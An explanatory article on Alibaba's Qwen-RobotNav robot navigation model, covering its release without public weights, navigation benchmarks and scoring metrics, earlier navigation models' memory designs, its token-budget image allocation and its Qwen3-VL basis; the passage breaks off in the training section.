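# Qwen-RobotNav, Alibaba's robot navigation model of June 2026

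## What Alibaba released and how robot navigation is scored

Qwen-RobotNav is an AI model that steers mobile robots. It takes a command in ordinary language and pictures from the robot's cameras, and it outputs a short path of eight waypoints, each giving a position (how far forward and how far to the side) and a heading. The robot moves along the path, the cameras supply new pictures, and the model computes the next stretch. Alibaba's Qwen team, best known for its language models, built RobotNav on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text).

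Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the Qwen team's own *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026). Its headline results cover two sizes, 4B and 8B, which have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Tests of how performance changes with size also include a smaller 2B version. The report's abstract on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and papers, mistakenly describes the model as "built on Qwen-RobotNav" and repeats the error in the next sentence. The report itself has Qwen3-VL in both places.

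### The suite and who can use it

Alibaba released RobotNav on 16 June 2026 as one of three models in the Qwen-Robot Suite. RobotNav moves a robot from place to place. Qwen-RobotManip controls arms and hands, turning camera images and a command into grasping motions. Qwen-RobotWorld is a video model that generates what a camera would see next, given the current view and a description of an action. The three models work separately or together. Each has a language interface that lets a general Qwen model call it as a tool (The Context, *Qwen Ships a Robot Foundation Model Suite*, 2026).

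Selected enterprise clients of Alibaba Cloud were pilot testing the suite by the day of the launch, according to Chen (2026) in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models*. Chen attributes this to Alibaba, which owns the newspaper that ran the article, the South China Morning Post. Mid-East.Info's *Entering the Physical AI Era*, which reads like Alibaba's press text, adds that the customers work in robotics. Neither article names a customer or describes the pilots, so they show little beyond commercial interest.

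The public could not download the model at launch, although the technical report gives the address of a repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The Context reports that users of the discussion site Hacker News checked Qwen's pages that day and found no weights, the trained numbers needed to run the model. One commenter pointed out that the training scripts were missing too. Chat2Robot, the browser demonstration that Alibaba opened alongside the suite, supports only the manipulation model.

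Little had changed six weeks later. In late July 2026, Qwen's list of GitHub repositories showed RobotNav as public and last updated on 30 June, but with no programming language or licence. GitHub normally displays the main language of any repository that holds code, so the blank suggests that this one holds only documents. Without a licence, outsiders have no general permission to reuse what is there. The same list shows Python and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for another repository, Qwen-AgentWorld. On Hugging Face, Qwen's collections include Qwen3-VL but nothing from the robot suite. This is weaker evidence, because the list of collections is undated and collections need not include every model. The clearest evidence is a README on GitHub, in which the Qwen team wrote that there was "currently no plan to release the model weights" of RobotManip or RobotNav.

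As of late July 2026, outsiders could read about RobotNav but could not run it, and no later release was known by early December. Alibaba chose to withhold particular models while continuing to release others. In September 2026, the Qwen team released Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B, a separate model that interprets driving scenes and plans a vehicle's movements. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases open-source model for autonomous driving* (2026) describes it as open source.

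The closed weights make the results harder to trust, because a laboratory that doubts a benchmark score can't download the model and repeat the test. It would have to train its own copy from the published description, starting from Qwen3-VL and reassembling the training data. At the launch, The Context noted that the suite's scores came from Qwen's own test setup and that nobody outside Qwen had reproduced them on real robots. RobotManip is arguably an exception, because it topped RoboChallenge, which Li Jia's Chinese launch report, *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列*, describes as a third-party evaluation on physical machines. However, that result is for grasping and handling objects, so it doesn't support the navigation scores.

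### Five kinds of task

Researchers have usually treated navigation as several problems, with separate benchmarks and often separate models. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* describes one model trained on five families of these problems.

In **route following**, a person describes the way, such as "leave the bedroom, go past the sofa and stop beside the fridge". The robot has to match each phrase to something in view, keep the steps in order, and recognise when it has reached the end. Researchers call this instruction following or vision-and-language navigation (VLN).

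**Going to a point** means reaching a given position, such as a charging dock four metres ahead and two to the left, without being told the route. Language hardly matters. The hard part is getting round the walls and furniture in between, sometimes through another room. The Qwen team also puts simple commands such as "turn left 90 degrees" in this family.

In **object finding**, the robot is given an object to look for but not its location. Li gives the example of a robot dog whose owner has forgotten where a suitcase is. The robot needs some memory of which rooms it has checked, and it helps to have a sense of where suitcases tend to be.

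A robot that tracks a person, such as a luggage cart following its owner through a busy station, must keep that person in view, anticipate where they will walk, and recognize them again after someone else crosses in front.

**Driving.** A car approaching a junction needs a path for the next few seconds that suits the road and the other traffic. Speeds and distances are far greater than indoors, and errors are far more dangerous.

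Accounts of the launch don't all list the same five tasks. The Context replaces going to a point with embodied question answering, in which a robot has to explore a building to answer a question about it. Mid-East.Info gives "Where did I leave my badge" as a typical question, along with a request to check whether a green umbrella is still at a coffee shop. In Alibaba's system, RobotNav does not handle such requests alone. A general language model acting as a planner breaks the request into steps, calls RobotNav to navigate, and works out the answer from what the cameras recorded. Question answering therefore tests a combination of models, whereas RobotNav can attempt each of the five training families by itself.

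### How a simulated test runs

Most of the indoor evidence comes from simulators. Testing thousands of routes with a physical robot would take months, and no two laboratories have the same building. A simulator gives every model the same rooms and starting points.

The simulated rooms are copies of real ones. Surveyors carry a depth-sensing camera through a house or an office, and software combines the pictures into a three-dimensional model with the original colours and textures. The Qwen team uses two large collections of these scans, Matterport3D and HM3D. A program such as Habitat then loads a scanned building and places a virtual robot inside it.

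A single trial is called an episode. The simulator places the robot at a chosen position and heading, supplies the command, and renders the view from each camera. The navigation model receives these images and returns a movement. The simulator then moves the robot accordingly, unless a wall is in the way, and renders the new view. This cycle repeats until the robot stops on its own or reaches a fixed step limit. The benchmark then compares the robot's path with the goal.

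In early versions of the route-following test, the robot jumped between preset viewpoints a couple of metres apart, so it could not bump into a chair or end up slightly off course. The most important benchmark for RobotNav's route following is VLN-CE, where CE stands for "continuous environments". In it, the robot can move anywhere on the open floor, so it can collide with things and small errors add up.

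Benchmarks divide their test routes into seen and unseen splits. The seen split uses new routes through buildings the model trained in, while the unseen split uses buildings absent from the training data. Researchers give more weight to unseen results because a model can do well on a seen split partly by having learned the floor plans. The headline VLN-CE figures in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* come from unseen splits. For a model trained on many tasks, a building counts as unseen only if it is missing from the training data for every task. Unseen buildings still resemble the training buildings, since the scans come from the same kind of equipment, nobody walks through the rooms, and the lighting never changes.

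### What the scores measure

Route-following papers commonly report five scores, and object-search papers report several of them too. Tracking and driving benchmarks use their own measures.

*Navigation error* is the distance between where the robot stopped and the goal, averaged over all episodes. Lower is better. Benchmarks such as VLN-CE measure it along the walkable floor, so a robot on the wrong side of a wall can have a large error even if it is close to the goal in a straight line. A few episodes that end very far from the goal can give a mostly good model a poor average.

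*Success rate* (SR) is the share of episodes that meet the benchmark's condition for success. In route following, the robot usually has to stop within 3 metres of the goal. This limit is generous, since a robot that meets it may still be too far away to reach its target. Object-search benchmarks generally set a tighter limit, which is one reason success rates from different tasks are not directly comparable.

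*Oracle success* counts an episode as successful if the robot came within the limit at any moment, even if it didn't stop there. The name refers to an imagined oracle that tells the robot when to stop. Oracle success can never be lower than success rate, and the gap between them shows how often the robot reached the right place but failed to recognise it. Used alone, the score is easy to inflate, because a robot that wanders through every room will eventually pass the goal.

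*SPL*, short for success weighted by path length, deals with the wandering. For $N$ episodes,

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ \ell_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest walkable path from start to goal, and $p_i$ is the distance the robot covered. If the shortest path is 10 m and the robot succeeds after walking 12.5 m, the episode scores 10 / 12.5 = 0.8. A failed episode scores 0 regardless of the distance covered. The "max" in the formula prevents scores above 1 when a robot stops just inside the 3-metre limit and has walked less than the full shortest path.

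Four invented episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 m, show how the scores can pull apart:

| What the robot did | Distance walked | Final distance to goal | Success | Oracle success | SPL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a slight detour and stopped near the goal | 12.5 m | 1 m | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Went straight there and stopped a little short | 8 m | 2 m | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Passed within 1 m of the goal and kept going | 16 m | 6 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
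| Took a wrong turn at the start | 11 m | 9 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **4.5 m** | **50%** | **75%** | **0.45** |

If this robot judged better when to stop, its success rate would rise from 50% to 75%, even if it got no better at finding its way. Its average navigation error of 4.5 m is not close to the error in any of the four episodes.

None of these four scores measures whether the robot followed the instruction. A robot told to go through the kitchen can take the hallway instead and still get full marks if it stops in the right place. Following the instruction can even lower SPL, because many of the routes described in RxR, one of the two datasets in VLN-CE, are deliberately longer than the shortest path. A robot that perfectly follows a 15 m route when the shortest path is 10 m gets an SPL of 10 / 15, or about 0.67.

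*nDTW* (normalised dynamic time warping) fills this gap by comparing the whole track with the route that the instruction describes. It treats both as lists of points and pairs them off in order from start to finish. One point may pair with several on the other track, so that a robot is not penalised merely for moving slowly. Of all the possible pairings, the method takes the one with the smallest total distance, written DTW, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

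$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\, d}\right)$$

$R$ is the reference route, $|R|$ the number of points on it, $Q$ the robot's track, and $d$ the success distance, normally 3 m. If the reference route has ten points and the robot moves parallel to it, always 1 m to one side, with its track also recorded as ten points, the total distance is 10 m and the score is exp(−10/30), or about 0.72. At 3 m to one side, the score falls to about 0.37, although the robot may well end close enough to the goal to count as a success.

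None of the five formulas directly includes collisions, so a robot that scrapes along a sofa on its way to the fridge can score as well as one that avoids the sofa.

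## Earlier navigation models and how they remembered what they saw

A robot told to turn left after the second doorway can't tell from its current view whether it is looking at the first doorway or the second, so it needs earlier pictures too. A vision-language model cuts each picture into patches and converts them into visual tokens, which the language model takes as input. At 256 tokens per picture, a route of 120 steps produces about 31,000 tokens with one camera and about 123,000 with four. A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens, and it slows down long before it reaches that limit.

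Discarding frames is risky because different tasks need different parts of the past. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* contrasts route following, where the robot may have to recall a landmark from dozens of steps ago, with tracking a person, where the last few frames matter and older ones are noise. In object search, the robot needs to remember which rooms it has checked until the object comes into view, and after that it mostly needs recent frames.

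### Shrinking the old pictures

*NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compromises by keeping every picture but storing the old ones coarsely. It averages neighbouring patches until the current picture takes up 64 tokens and each earlier picture only 4. Every picture also gets one token for whatever in it is relevant to the instruction. Three hundred pictures then take up 1,560 tokens instead of 76,800.

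The NaVid team also tested whether storing past views as images worked better than describing them in text. For the text versions, one AI model captioned each frame and another condensed the captions into a history. A version given only text never succeeded, but this proves little because it had no image even of the current view. A fairer comparison was a version given the current image and the written history. It succeeded on 23.5% of R2R routes in unseen buildings, compared with 37.4% for NaVid. Better captions might close some of that gap, but writing them took about 2.7 seconds per step, roughly twice NaVid's time.

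NaVid needed 1.2 to 1.5 seconds for a single action, and its history kept growing. *Uni-NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorted the pictures by age. The current picture keeps 64 tokens, each of the 64 before it keeps 4, and anything older keeps 1. When a picture enters the oldest group, the system compares it with the one stored just before and averages the two if they are nearly identical, so a robot waiting in a corridor adds almost nothing to its long-term memory. Even if no pictures merge, 300 of them take up 555 tokens. However, a whole room may shrink to a single token, which can hardly preserve where in the room the door was.

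Wei, Wan and colleagues (2025) objected to this kind of averaging in *StreamVLN*. It hurt performance substantially in their experiments, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the averaged tokens and those the language model had been trained to process. Their system drops repeated material instead. It treats a route as a long conversation in which each new picture is a question and each movement is an answer. It keeps the latest turns in a sliding window, along with the language model's intermediate results, so that the model doesn't have to process the same pictures again. It also keeps a fixed number of frames from the older turns.

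An optional pruning step then uses depth measurements to locate each patch in the building. If several frames show the same spot, it keeps only the newest patch. Pruning removed 28% of the memory tokens on R2R with no noticeable loss of performance, although the memory in that test held just eight frames.

### Splitting the work between two models

Wei and colleagues call their sliding window "fast" and their older frames "slow", but both belong to one model. In InternVLA-N1 and DualVLN, the same words refer to two separate parts, a slow planner that decides where to go next and a fast controller that turns the decision into movement. *ABot-N0* (Chu, Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists InternVLA-N1 twice in a comparison, once with the slow planner alone, which uses one ordinary camera, and once with both parts, which also use depth. The first two names on the DualVLN paper, *Ground Slow,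 Move Fast*, are Meng Wei and Chenyang Wan, according to the reference list of *SimpleVLN* (2026). They are also the first two names on the StreamVLN paper.

The argument for separating reasoning from steering is that they need to run at different speeds. A plan may hold for several seconds, but a robot has to react much sooner when somebody steps in front of it. *ABot-N1* (2026), which appeared a month after RobotNav, gives this as a main reason for its two-part design. Its slow model marks a point in the camera image, and its fast model steers towards that point until the slow model marks a new one.

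*OmniNav* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores past pictures with the camera's position and heading. Its fast part uses a limited sample of these, for example 20 pictures, to navigate the current leg of the journey.

The slow part organises its memory by place, using a map of explored and unexplored space. It finds the boundaries between the two and, for each one, retrieves the old picture that best shows what lies in that direction. If the robot is looking for a toilet, for example, the slow part gives priority to a boundary that seems to lead to a bathroom. If the target already appears in an old picture, it sends the robot there. This method suits object search, but it requires a three-dimensional map, which NaVid and Uni-NaVid do not use.

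### Spending a fixed budget

NavFoM, short for Navigation Foundation Model, is the earlier model closest to RobotNav. In *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to follow routes, find objects, track people and drive. Its training data came from wheeled and four-legged robots, drones and cars, with varying numbers of cameras. Each picture carries a marker for its time and camera direction, so the language model can distinguish rear views from front views.

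Like NaVid, NavFoM gives the current pictures 64 tokens each and older ones 4. With several cameras even that can add up to too much, so the authors set a ceiling, the token budget, and drop frames to stay under it. When the robot is at step $T$, the chance of keeping the frame from step $t$ is

$$P(t) = (1-\epsilon)\,e^{k(t-T)/T} + \epsilon$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so even the oldest frame has at least a one in ten chance of being kept. The value of $k$ determines how steeply the chance falls with age, and it is calculated for each route length so that the expected number of tokens fits the budget. The idea of making the chance fall with age comes from the "forgetting curve", the pattern by which human memories fade.

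Four cameras and a budget of 2,048 tokens leave room for about 89 past steps. At step 122, which the authors give as a typical length for RxR, the formula keeps the oldest frame about 52% of the time. At step 400, it keeps the oldest frame 10% of the time and a frame from halfway along the route 12% of the time.

ABot-N0 keeps its long-term memory outside the navigation model. The model receives the current views to the left, front and right, plus a buffer of past frames. A separate planner, also a vision-language model, uses a layered map of rooms, the connections between them, and objects. If someone asks the robot to find an oven and the map already contains a kitchen, the planner first sends ABot-N0 to the kitchen's coordinates, then instructs it to look for the oven. The authors chose this order because ABot-N0's object search gets worse over long distances, while its navigation to a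 given point still works well. If a search fails, the planner reviews what happened and makes a new plan.

### From single steps to paths

The models' outputs changed along with their memories. The earlier models choose from a short list of movements, and the later ones produce a path.

| Model | Published | Output of one call | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | February 2024 | One action in words, such as "move forward 75 cm" | 1.2–1.5 s |
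| Uni-NaVid | December 2024 | Four actions: 25 cm forward, a 30-degree turn, or stop | about 0.2 s |
| StreamVLN | July 2025 | Four short actions | 0.27 s |
| NavFoM | September 2025 | Eight waypoints | up to 0.5 s |
| OmniNav | September 2025 | Five waypoints, each with a flag for arrival | about 0.2 s |
| ABot-N0 | February 2026 | Five waypoints | about 0.5 s |

The times come from different computers, so they can't be used to rank the designs. StreamVLN and NavFoM ran on a remote machine with a powerful graphics card, while ABot-N0 ran on a small computer on the robot.

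If half the training examples pass a table on the left and half on the right, a model trained to draw paths by minimising its average error may aim for the middle and hit the table. OmniNav and ABot-N0 use flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of the possible paths. NavFoM predicts a single path directly with a small network, which is simpler but more prone to this problem.

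### The people and the two Alibaba teams

The first two contributors listed in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* are Jiazhao Zhang and Gengze Zhou. Zhang was first author of Uni-NaVid and joint first author of NaVid and NavFoM, which he worked on at Peking University and the robotics company Galbot. Zhou, then at the University of Adelaide, co-wrote NaVid and NavFoM. NavFoM also has RobotNav's eight waypoints and token budget, so RobotNav continues a line of work that began outside Alibaba.

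Alibaba's mapping unit, Amap, developed a separate line of navigation models. Two of them, OmniNav and ABot-N0, share several authors, including Zedong Chu, Shichao Xie and Junjun Hu. Amap published ABot-N0 four months before the Qwen team released RobotNav, and the two models cover much the same tasks. ABot-N0 itself contains a Qwen language model, Qwen3-4B, and OmniNav starts from an earlier Qwen vision-language model. StreamVLN and NavFoM also use a Qwen language model.

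The Qwen team's earlier Qwen-VLA, from May 2026, covers manipulation and navigation in one model, while the suite released a month later has a separate model for each. *Robostral Navigate* (2026), a paper from the French company Mistral, lists two versions of Qwen-VLA among the navigators that use one ordinary camera. Both score below RobotNav on route following in that setting. This fits the idea that a specialised model navigates better, but the scores alone can't separate the effect of specialising from that of different training data.

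### Was an adjustable memory new?

In its report, the Qwen team justifies RobotNav's design by claiming that no existing model let an outside agent change the observation strategy while the robot was running. The observation strategy determines which past images the model uses and in how much detail. As examples, the report says that NavFoM samples frames uniformly, that ABot-N0 keeps only a sliding window, and that neither strategy can change after deployment.

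The description of NavFoM is wrong. Uniform sampling would give every past frame the same chance of being kept, but NavFoM's formula favours recent ones. Zhang and colleagues criticise uniform sampling for capturing too little of the recent past. NavFoM's token budget is also adjustable, and changing it alters what the model remembers. In the four-camera example, lowering the budget from 2,048 to 1,600 tokens cuts the oldest frame's chance of being kept at step 122 from about 52% to 28%. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the mistake, since both papers have the same first author.

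The Qwen team's account of ABot-N0 is harder to judge. *ABot-N0* describes a buffer of "relevant" past frames but gives no rule for choosing them, so the model may use a sliding window, but the paper doesn't say so. The Qwen team also leaves out of its argument that ABot-N0's planner already picked the kind of task for each stage, such as going to a point and then finding an object. That choice is half of what RobotNav offers a planner.

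StreamVLN is another partial exception. Wei and colleagues switched its pruning on at test time, for the memory alone or for all stored frames, without retraining the model. But they changed the setting between tests, and no planner changed it during a route.

The claim holds in a narrower form, since none of these systems' papers describes an outside planner that sets the token budget, the preference for recent frames and the method of choosing frames separately for each call. NavFoM automatically sets the preference for recent frames from the budget, the number of cameras and the length of the route, so a planner could not strengthen it for tracking a person without changing the budget. RobotNav has separate settings for the budget and the preference for recent frames.

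## How Qwen-RobotNav turns camera images into a path

Suppose a robot with four cameras has left the bedroom and is passing the sofa on its way to the fridge. To get the next stretch of path, the software around the model picks some of the pictures taken so far, shrinks each one to a size that depends on its age and which camera took it, and labels it in words. Qwen3-VL processes the labelled pictures together with the command, and a small extra network converts the result into eight waypoints.

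That extra network is the only new part inside the model. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* stresses that Qwen3-VL's own architecture did not need to change. Most of the design therefore concerns how the images are prepared, especially how many visual tokens each one gets.

### Which pictures, and how sharp

The software first chooses which time steps to keep, each with a picture from every camera. In "latest" mode it keeps the most recent ones. In "random" mode it picks them at random from the whole route, so they may still include a picture of a doorway that the robot passed two minutes ago.

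The number of moments to keep is also a choice. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of RobotNav's interface rebuilt for another navigation model, which keeps at most 16 moments, always including the first and the current one. The paper's lead author, Gengze Zhou, also worked on RobotNav, so the rebuilt version is probably close to the original, though details may differ.

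Each moment then gets a weight. If the $T'$ moments have numbers from 0 for the oldest to $T'-1$ for the newest, the weight of moment $t$ is

$$\omega_t = \exp\left(\gamma\,\frac{t}{T'-1}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the temporal decay. The oldest moment has a weight of 1 and the newest a weight of $e^{\gamma}$, which is about 2.7 when $\gamma$ is 1, 7.4 when it is 2, and 20 when it is 3. If $\gamma$ were 0, all moments would count equally. If there is only one moment, its weight is 1.

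The formula weights each moment by its rank among those kept, not by its age in seconds. The oldest of four moments gets the same weight whether it was three steps ago or a hundred. So in random mode, an early landmark doesn't lose weight as the route gets longer, if the random draw includes it.

The software calculates each picture's weight by multiplying a weight for the moment it was taken by a weight for the camera that took it. In the Qwen team's example, the front camera has a weight of 2, each side camera 1 and the rear camera 0.5. The front view shows the obstacles, the free floor and often the goal, while the team considers the rear view mostly redundant.

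Next, the software divides the token budget B among the pictures. It first gives every picture a minimum of a few tokens, so that none disappears, then divides the rest in proportion to the pictures' weights. If this puts a picture above a fixed maximum, the software cuts it back to the maximum and divides the surplus among the pictures still below, again by weight. This can push more pictures over the maximum, so the software repeats the step until none is over.

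A budget can also be larger than the pictures can use. With a ceiling of 256 tokens per picture, four cameras can use at most 1,024 tokens at the first moment of a route, so the software lowers a budget of 2,048 to 1,024. At the second moment, eight pictures at 256 tokens each use exactly 2,048. From the third moment on, some pictures have to shrink.

### An example with sixteen pictures

For example, four cameras at four moments produce sixteen pictures. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, $\gamma = 2$, and a floor of 4 and a ceiling of 256 tokens per picture, the floor uses 16 × 4 = 64 tokens and leaves 1,984. The moments have weights of 1, 1.95, 3.79 and 7.39, from oldest to newest. Multiplying these by the camera weights above and adding up the results for all sixteen pictures gives about 63.6, so each unit of weight gets 31.2 tokens.

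The newest front view has a weight of 14.8, which would bring it to 465 tokens including the floor. The ceiling cuts it to 256 and frees 209 tokens for the other fifteen pictures. With these, the newest left and right views would rise to 266 tokens each, and the front view from one moment earlier to 273. The software cuts all three to 256 and passes the surplus, about 38 tokens, to the remaining twelve. None of those reaches the ceiling, and the allocation is finished:

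| Moment | Front | Right | Back | Left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 256 | 256 | 140 | 256 | 908 |
| One earlier | 256 | 144 | 74 | 144 | 618 |
| Two earlier | 148 | 76 | 40 | 76 | 340 |
| Oldest | 78 | 41 | 22 | 41 | 182 |

These token counts limit the size of each picture. Qwen3-VL divides a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and merges every two-by-two block of patches into one token, so a token covers 32 × 32 pixels. The newest front view, with 256 tokens, can be 512 × 512 pixels, while the oldest rear view, with 22 tokens, can be only about 150 × 150. A sofa would probably still be recognisable at that size, but the writing on a door sign would not.

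The actual pictures are slightly smaller, because their sides have to be multiples of 32 pixels. Zhou and colleagues' version keeps each picture's proportions when fitting it to this grid, which can leave some tokens unused. If both sides round down, a square picture allotted 22 tokens shrinks to 128 × 128 pixels and uses only 16. A 4:3 picture allotted 256 tokens becomes 576 × 416 pixels and uses 234.

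The ceiling weakens the preference for recent pictures and for the front camera that is built into the weights. The newest moment gets five times as many tokens as the oldest, although its weight is 7.4 times as large. The newest front view gets no more tokens than the views to the left and right, although the front camera has twice the weight. Raising $\gamma$ still clearly reduces the tokens given to old pictures. The oldest front view gets 136 tokens at $\gamma = 1$, 78 at $\gamma = 2$ and 47 at $\gamma = 3$.

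The settings have no effect when the budget is large enough to keep every picture at full size. With a budget of 4,096, all sixteen pictures would get 256 tokens whatever the value of $\gamma$. With one camera and a budget of 2,048, pictures would shrink only if the robot kept more than eight moments.

A longer history leaves fewer tokens for each image. Zhou and colleagues test their model with four cameras, up to 16 moments, a total budget of 3,072 tokens and a ceiling of 196 tokens per image. At those settings, with $\gamma = 2$ and the same camera weights and floor as in the example, RobotNav's rule would give the newest front view about 181 tokens and the oldest rear view about 10, enough for a picture roughly 100 pixels square.

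### A rule that ignores what the pictures show

The Qwen team calls the allocation rule an "empirically proven heuristic" and expects that a more principled method could improve on it. One weakness is that the rule depends only on which camera took a picture and when. A picture of a blank wall gets as many tokens as a picture of a doorway taken by the same camera at the same moment in another route. If the robot stands still for ten steps, ten nearly identical views share the token budget.

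Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this in October 2026. Their model multiplies each picture's weight by a score for how much the picture differs from the last one it kept from the same camera. To compute this score, it shrinks both pictures to 64 × 64 pixels and finds the average difference in their colour values, as a share of the largest possible difference. It then multiplies this share by five and limits the result to between 0.05 and 1. A picture that differs by 20% or more therefore keeps its full weight, while an exact repeat keeps a twentieth of it. The first picture from each camera always keeps its full weight. The idea comes from video compression, which stores occasional complete pictures and mostly just the changes between them.

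Zhou and colleagues trained models with and without the score on three mixtures of data. On the broadest mixture, the score raised the 8B model's success rate in unseen buildings by 2.1 percentage points on R2R and 2.6 on RxR. The 4B model gained 1.1 and 1.4 points. On the two narrower mixtures, however, the 4B model did slightly worse on R2R with the score than without it. None of these models was RobotNav, but the versions without the score used RobotNav's rule, so the results suggest that the rule wastes some tokens. The score also has a weakness, because a change in lighting counts as much as a new room.

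### What RobotNav inherits from Qwen3-VL

Once the pictures are the right size, they pass through Qwen3-VL, which consists of an image encoder, a merger and a language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

The encoder uses a design called SigLIP-2, which its developers trained to match pictures with text. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, known as features, that describe the patch in the context of the whole picture. Many image encoders accept only one picture size. The Qwen team trained SigLIP-2 further on pictures of many sizes and changed how it represents positions, so it can tell where a patch lies in a picture of any shape. RobotNav's allocation relies on this flexibility, since almost every picture in the example above differs in size from the next one taken by the same camera.

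The 2B and 4B Qwen3-VL models use an image encoder with 300 million parameters, and the larger models use one with 400 million. RobotNav-8B therefore differs from RobotNav-4B in its image encoder as well as its language model, so a gap between their scores may not be due to the language model alone.

The merger is a two-layer network that combines the features of four neighbouring patches into one visual token, in the same format the language model uses for words.

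RobotNav shrinks each picture before encoding it, whereas NaVid and Uni-NaVid encoded the picture first and then averaged the result down. The language model therefore receives ordinary tokens from a small picture, a kind of input Qwen3-VL was trained on. This should avoid the mismatch that StreamVLN blamed for the poor results of averaging.

The drawback is repeated work. In "latest" mode with the example's settings, a front view gets 256 tokens when it is new and 148 two moments later. The encoder has to process it again at the smaller size, and the language model can't reuse its earlier calculations the way StreamVLN does.

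#### DeepStack

The early layers of an image encoder tend to respond to edges and textures, and the later layers to whole objects. In a simple design, the language model receives only the output of the last layer. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels inside the encoder, using a mechanism called DeepStack. In the larger encoder, which has 27 layers, these levels lie about one-third and two-thirds of the way up and near the top. Separate mergers convert the features, and the model adds them to the existing visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model, so the number of tokens stays the same.

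The original DeepStack served a different purpose from the version in Qwen3-VL. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), the original combined a small overview of a picture with crops from a larger copy, so the later layers received finer detail. In Qwen3-VL, all the features come from the same grid of patches in one picture, so DeepStack can't restore detail that RobotNav lost by shrinking an old view to 22 tokens.

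The Qwen team describes the features from several levels as "critical for spatial reasoning" but reports no test of RobotNav without them. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of another vision-language model, similar in size, trained with and without DeepStack. It reports that DeepStack made training converge faster but brought no meaningful gain on benchmarks. Of ten scores, the version with DeepStack was ahead on five, behind on four and level on one. Nobody has shown that DeepStack helps with navigation, but it may, since these benchmarks did not involve steering a robot.

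#### Room in the language model

The language model belongs to the Qwen3 series and processes the pictures, their labels and the command as one sequence. Speed is a stronger reason for a small token budget than the model's input limit, because the robot needs a new path several times a second. The Qwen team says the budget is necessary because the pictures from a long route would soon exceed what any language model can take in. That overstates the problem for Qwen3-VL, which accepts sequences of 262,144 tokens. Four cameras at 256 tokens each would take 256 steps to reach that limit, and a budget of 4,096 tokens uses less than 2% of it.

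### Labels in ordinary words

A visual token doesn't indicate which camera it came from. Qwen3-VL encodes the order of the tokens, but the same position can correspond to the left camera on one robot and the rear camera on another.

RobotNav uses text labels to mark the time step and camera of each picture. The input sequence starts with "Time step 0", followed by "Front View" and the tokens of that picture, then the name and picture of each remaining camera in order around the robot. The next group starts with "Time step 1". On a robot with six cameras, the names include "Front Right View". The command comes after all the pictures.

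Zhang and colleagues' NavFoM used specially trained codes for this. A language model has to learn what such codes mean, whereas Qwen3-VL had already learned words like "front" and "left" before its navigation training began. The Qwen team also tried giving the direction in numbers, such as "right 90 degrees", and found that names worked slightly better, though it doesn't publish the scores.

The time labels resemble those Qwen3-VL already used for video, except that they count steps instead of seconds. Qwen3-VL's predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, encoded each frame's time in position codes, which worked poorly on long videos and required training on many different frame rates. For Qwen3-VL, the team switched to writing the time as text before each group of frames, for example "3.0 seconds".

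The prompt also specifies what kind of machine the model is steering. It begins "Imagine you are a robot programmed for navigation tasks" for an indoor robot and "Imagine you are a car programmed for autonomous driving" for a car. The Qwen team says these openings draw on different parts of what the language model has learned, such as the layout of homes for the robot and traffic rules for the car. That is plausible, but the team reports no experiment that swapped or removed the opening, and the camera images alone would usually show whether the machine is in a kitchen or on a road.

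The team also states that a new platform, such as a drone, needs only a new prompt. This can't be entirely right for a drone, because RobotNav's waypoints have a forward position, a sideways position and a heading, but no height. The model could steer a drone at a constant altitude but could not make it climb over a fence.

### From the language model to eight waypoints

Qwen3-VL answers questions by producing text one token at a time. RobotNav skips this step when it plans a path. It feeds the language model's final hidden state, a long list of numbers computed from the whole sequence, into the added network, which the Qwen team calls the action head. The action head has four layers, with 512 units in each hidden layer, and outputs 24 numbers at once, three for each of the eight waypoints.

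The action head is tiny. In the 8B model, where the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, it would have about 2.6 million parameters, or 0.03% of the total. The Qwen team kept it small so that the language model would have to do most of the spatial reasoning.

Other developers have built navigation models on Qwen3-VL without such a head. *LightNav-0* first outputs tokens that mark where the robot should go, then special action tokens, which a decoder converts into a path for the particular robot. This lets the language model express everything as tokens, but requires adding movement tokens to its vocabulary.

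In the standard simulator data that RobotNav trained on, one step is either 25 cm forward or a turn of 15 degrees. If the robot should turn 30 degrees to the left and then go straight, the first two waypoints are at its starting point, with headings of 15 and 30 degrees. Over the other six, the robot moves forward 25 cm at a time and ends 1.30 m ahead and 0.75 m to the left of where it started. At this step length, a path of eight waypoints covers at most 2 m.

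In Zhou and colleagues' system, the robot moves only to the first waypoint of each path. The model then computes eight new waypoints from new camera images, so an error later in a path rarely matters.

The 24 numbers include no signal for having arrived. OmniNav attaches an arrival flag to each waypoint, but RobotNav indicates the end of a route only through waypoints that stop moving forward. Zhou and colleagues train their model on such endings by padding the last paths of each route with repeated stop positions. Whether RobotNav stops in time therefore depends on fairly small numbers. If the model predicts a few centimetres of movement at the fridge, the controlling software has to treat that as either a stop or slow movement.

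### Training the model on paths and text

The Qwen team started from the finished Qwen3-VL and trained all of it further, together with the new action head. The training minimises the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{W} - W^{*} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VL}}$$

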